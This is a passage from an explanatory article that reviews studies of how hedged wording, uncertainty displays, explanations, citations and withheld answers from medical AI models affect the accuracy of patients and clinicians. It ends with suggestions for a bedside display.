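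They were also more willing to follow wrong advice when it was worded tentatively. One tentative reply attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The confident errors were more blatant (one claimed that heartburn is never dangerous), so the difference may have nothing to do with tone, though a hedge might make bad advice sound reasonable.

The study is exploratory. An AI wrote the replies, everyone read them in the same order, and nobody checked whether readers could tell the two tones apart. Other hedges may work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal version had less effect.

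Standard disclaimers did no better than tone. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The symptom and the advice seem to have mattered more than the disclaimer.

Readers who do notice a hedging phrase may still misjudge how often answers with that phrase are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026) collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted which answers were right.

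| Phrase | People's rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The GPT-4o values are hard to read as probabilities, because the model would then never be right when it writes "likely". All eleven published values are also multiples of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests a ranking of 32 phrases. Even as a ranking, they place "very likely" as a weaker sign of a correct answer than "I think", although people read it as a much stronger one.

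Software can learn how likely a model's answer is to be correct when it uses a given phrase. On medical exam questions, Duan and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 for GPT-4o's phrases, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.034. But scaling corrects only the number assigned to the phrase, and the reader still sees "very likely". It would be safer for the developer to obtain a recalibrated percentage first, then have a program pick the phrase that people associate with it and print both, as in "very likely (85%)".

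### Marking the doubtful words

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They showed eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, to 192 Americans who didn't work in medicine. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before they decided.

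A quarter of the participants saw no indication of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage on each. The last group saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
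| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Most words in a fluent answer have a high probability, so a mostly unshaded page may look reassuring.

The shading can also understate the uncertainty of a long drug name, because the display averaged the log-probabilities of a word's tokens. Several near-certain tokens can hide an uncertain one, as in the earlier example of "anticholinergic toxicity".

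People who saw the diagram of arguments clicked on a link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Accuracy didn't suffer in this test, but a model that missed a guideline revision can't list it among the arguments, so a reader who doesn't look elsewhere won't find it.

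The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the source of the scores, because the shading used token probabilities and the other two displays used percentages that the model stated. The researchers recalibrated those percentages only for the diagram. They also didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, so better scores might have helped. The experiment provides no direct evidence about clinicians, who would know which words in a treatment plan are worth checking.

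### When an explanation helps

An explanation gives the reader something to test. Whether that helps depends on whether the reader can carry out the test.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

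The plain-language explanations had the largest effects on lay people. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (0.62 × 13 ≈ 0.38 × 21). Lay users would gain nearly 10 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. They would lose about 14 points on a topic where the advice has changed and the AI is right only 20% of the time.

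The physicians' accuracy stayed about the same even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Both groups did the same task, so this is fairly good evidence that expertise matters. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

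Explaining a model's reasoning may even help physicians correct its errors, as it did in the radiology study *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*). This doesn't really conflict with the dermatology study, where explanations did little harm to experienced doctors. The specialties and explanations differed, so the two papers alone don't explain why one group gained and the other only held steady.

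Both tasks involved images, though, which probably made the explanations easier to check. If a model says that a mole has an irregular border, a doctor can look at the border. A doctor can't check the answer to a guideline question this way. A model could defend "start mammograms at 50" by correctly explaining that, in the trials behind the 2016 recommendation, screening prevented far fewer deaths among women in their 40s than among women in their 60s. A doctor could follow the reasoning and still not learn that the Task Force had changed its advice.

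Physicians also deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion, and Columbia DBMI reports that this effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

### What a citation does to resistance

Citing a source is the obvious way to make an explanation checkable. Citations had a large but not always good effect on the 46 dermatology physicians who used the CORA assistant. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

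| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Without apparent support, the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 34% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in 8% of those where it would have misled them. With apparent support, these rates rose to 77% and 65%. The physicians switched far more often and had much more trouble telling good advice from bad.

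Physicians had reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. In the 144 decisions in the first column, CORA was right 121 times, so a physician who always accepted its answer would have been right 84% of the time. The physicians' final answers were right in 101 of them, or 70%. By this measure they resisted supported answers too often, even though their resistance to the wrong ones fell sharply.

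The drop from 92% to 35% is an association, since nobody assigned citations at random. A physician who already found an answer tempting may have read its source more generously, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been subtler errors. The two figures rest on 25 and 23 decisions, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%. The intervals are still far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

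These physicians worked in dermatology, most had years of experience, and all of them had answered before they saw CORA's advice. Neither expertise nor answering first protected them. The type of explanation therefore seems to matter as well. A description of an image sends a doctor back to the patient's image, whereas a citation invites the doctor to defer to a published authority. (That is a guess from separate studies. Testing it would mean giving the same doctors the same wrong answers and randomly assigning reasoning, citations, both or neither.)

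Citations help least when the advice is outdated, because the source does support the answer. A careful doctor who opens the 2016 mammogram statement will find the advice the model gave, and a check that the citation matches the answer would pass. The reader needs to see that the statement is out of date.

### Hiding the answer

A system could hide doubtful answers so that they don't mislead clinicians. Researchers call this selective prediction or abstention, and simulations of it usually assume that a clinician who gets no answer will do as well as one who never had an AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

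Each clinician assessed nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing. They assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers had marked as unreliable. The table covers only conditions whose scores were marked as unreliable.

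| | No AI | Unreliable score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Hiding the scores restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants benefited most. The bad scores had lowered their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 6 for physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference.

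However, clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI. They missed about 7 more cases in every 100 patients who had the condition, and made about 6 fewer false diagnoses in every 100 who didn't. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

Clinicians may have taken the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. If the model flags pneumonia and defers on heart failure, clinicians think of pneumonia first.

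A language model could cause the same problem by giving a list of diagnoses or a treatment plan with one item missing. The problem is less of a concern when the model declines to answer a single question, such as when to start screening, because there is no neighbouring answer to distract the reader.

### What a threshold costs

The experiment made hiding look cheap. The researchers picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions by hand, and only about 10% of those were right, so the system hid roughly one right prediction for every nine wrong ones. A confidence threshold can't do that. If a share $p$ of the hidden answers is correct, the number of right answers lost for each wrong one withheld is

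$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a calibrated model withholds every answer with confidence below a threshold $t$, it withholds fewer than $t/(1-t)$ right answers for each wrong one. This limit is 4 at a threshold of 80% and 9 at 90%. The actual ratio is usually lower, because many of the withheld answers have confidence well below the threshold.

The two-level model from the first worked example, with its 90% scores corrected to 75%, shows the difference. A threshold of 70% hides the 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right and 16 wrong, so it withholds 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. The 60 answers that remain are still only 75% accurate, so 15 of them are wrong.

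Results from Bentegeac and colleagues give an estimate for a real model, GPT-4o. Their best cut-off on token probability flagged 28 of every 100 answers, and hiding those would remove about two right answers for each wrong one. Using the best cut-off on the model's stated confidence would remove nearly four right answers for each wrong one.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what doctors do with the answers. In the CORA study, doctors who saw a right answer corrected their own mistake in 110 of 644 cases, or about 17 per 100. Doctors who saw a wrong answer abandoned a right one in 17 of 92 cases, or about 18 per 100. At those rates, if every error counts the same, showing an answer does more good than harm when it has at least a 52% chance of being right, so only answers below that threshold should be hidden.

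Errors are rarely equally serious. If one newly caused error is as bad as four missed corrections, the break-even point rises to about 81%. A hospital could reasonably set a low threshold for questions about identifying a rash and a high one for questions about drug doses.

This calculation assumes that doctors treat every answer alike, and that when an answer is withheld, they do as well as they did before seeing it. The respiratory study gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. The first would fail if doctors who saw a low score checked the answer themselves. Showing the answer with its score could then be better than hiding it.

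Withholding answers below a confidence threshold would not stop an outdated answer, such as "50, every two years", that the model gives with 95% confidence. It would also hide the model's justified doubts about other questions.

### A display for the bedside

For a clinician, the best-supported starting point is a short answer with a recalibrated percentage. If the display also uses a hedging phrase, software should choose it from the percentage instead of leaving the choice to the model. For a treatment plan, separate percentages for the drug and the dose make more sense than hedged wording, although none of these studies tested that format with clinicians.

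Reasoning is worth showing when the clinician can compare it with something at hand, such as a scan or a blood result. It should appear after the clinician has formed an opinion, at least when there is time. For guideline questions, a citation needs the dates when the advice applied and a clear notice if newer advice has replaced it. In the mammogram example, the screen would show "USPSTF 2016, replaced April 2024" above the quoted passage. Models used old documents much more safely when the prompt gave the date the advice ended. Doctors probably would too, but this needs to be tested in a trial.

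A system that withholds an answer should state what it has withheld and where the clinician can look for it. "No reliable dose found. Check the current hospital protocol" is better than a blank line in a plan. If the system leaves a condition off a list of diagnoses, it should add that it has not ruled that condition out. The respiratory study gives no assurance that such a reminder would work, since its participants had already received a similar one.

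The evidence for patients is weaker. Tentative wording and disclaimers were unreliable, none of the uncertainty displays made lay users more accurate, and fluent explanations were most harmful when the AI was wrong. When a decision has serious consequences, a patient-facing assistant should direct the user to a clinician, whatever its confidence. It could still help the patient prepare for that visit by explaining what remains uncertain and which questions to ask, as Xu suggests in the Columbia DBMI article. Another trial would need to test whether this help makes patients less attached to a wrong answer when they arrive.
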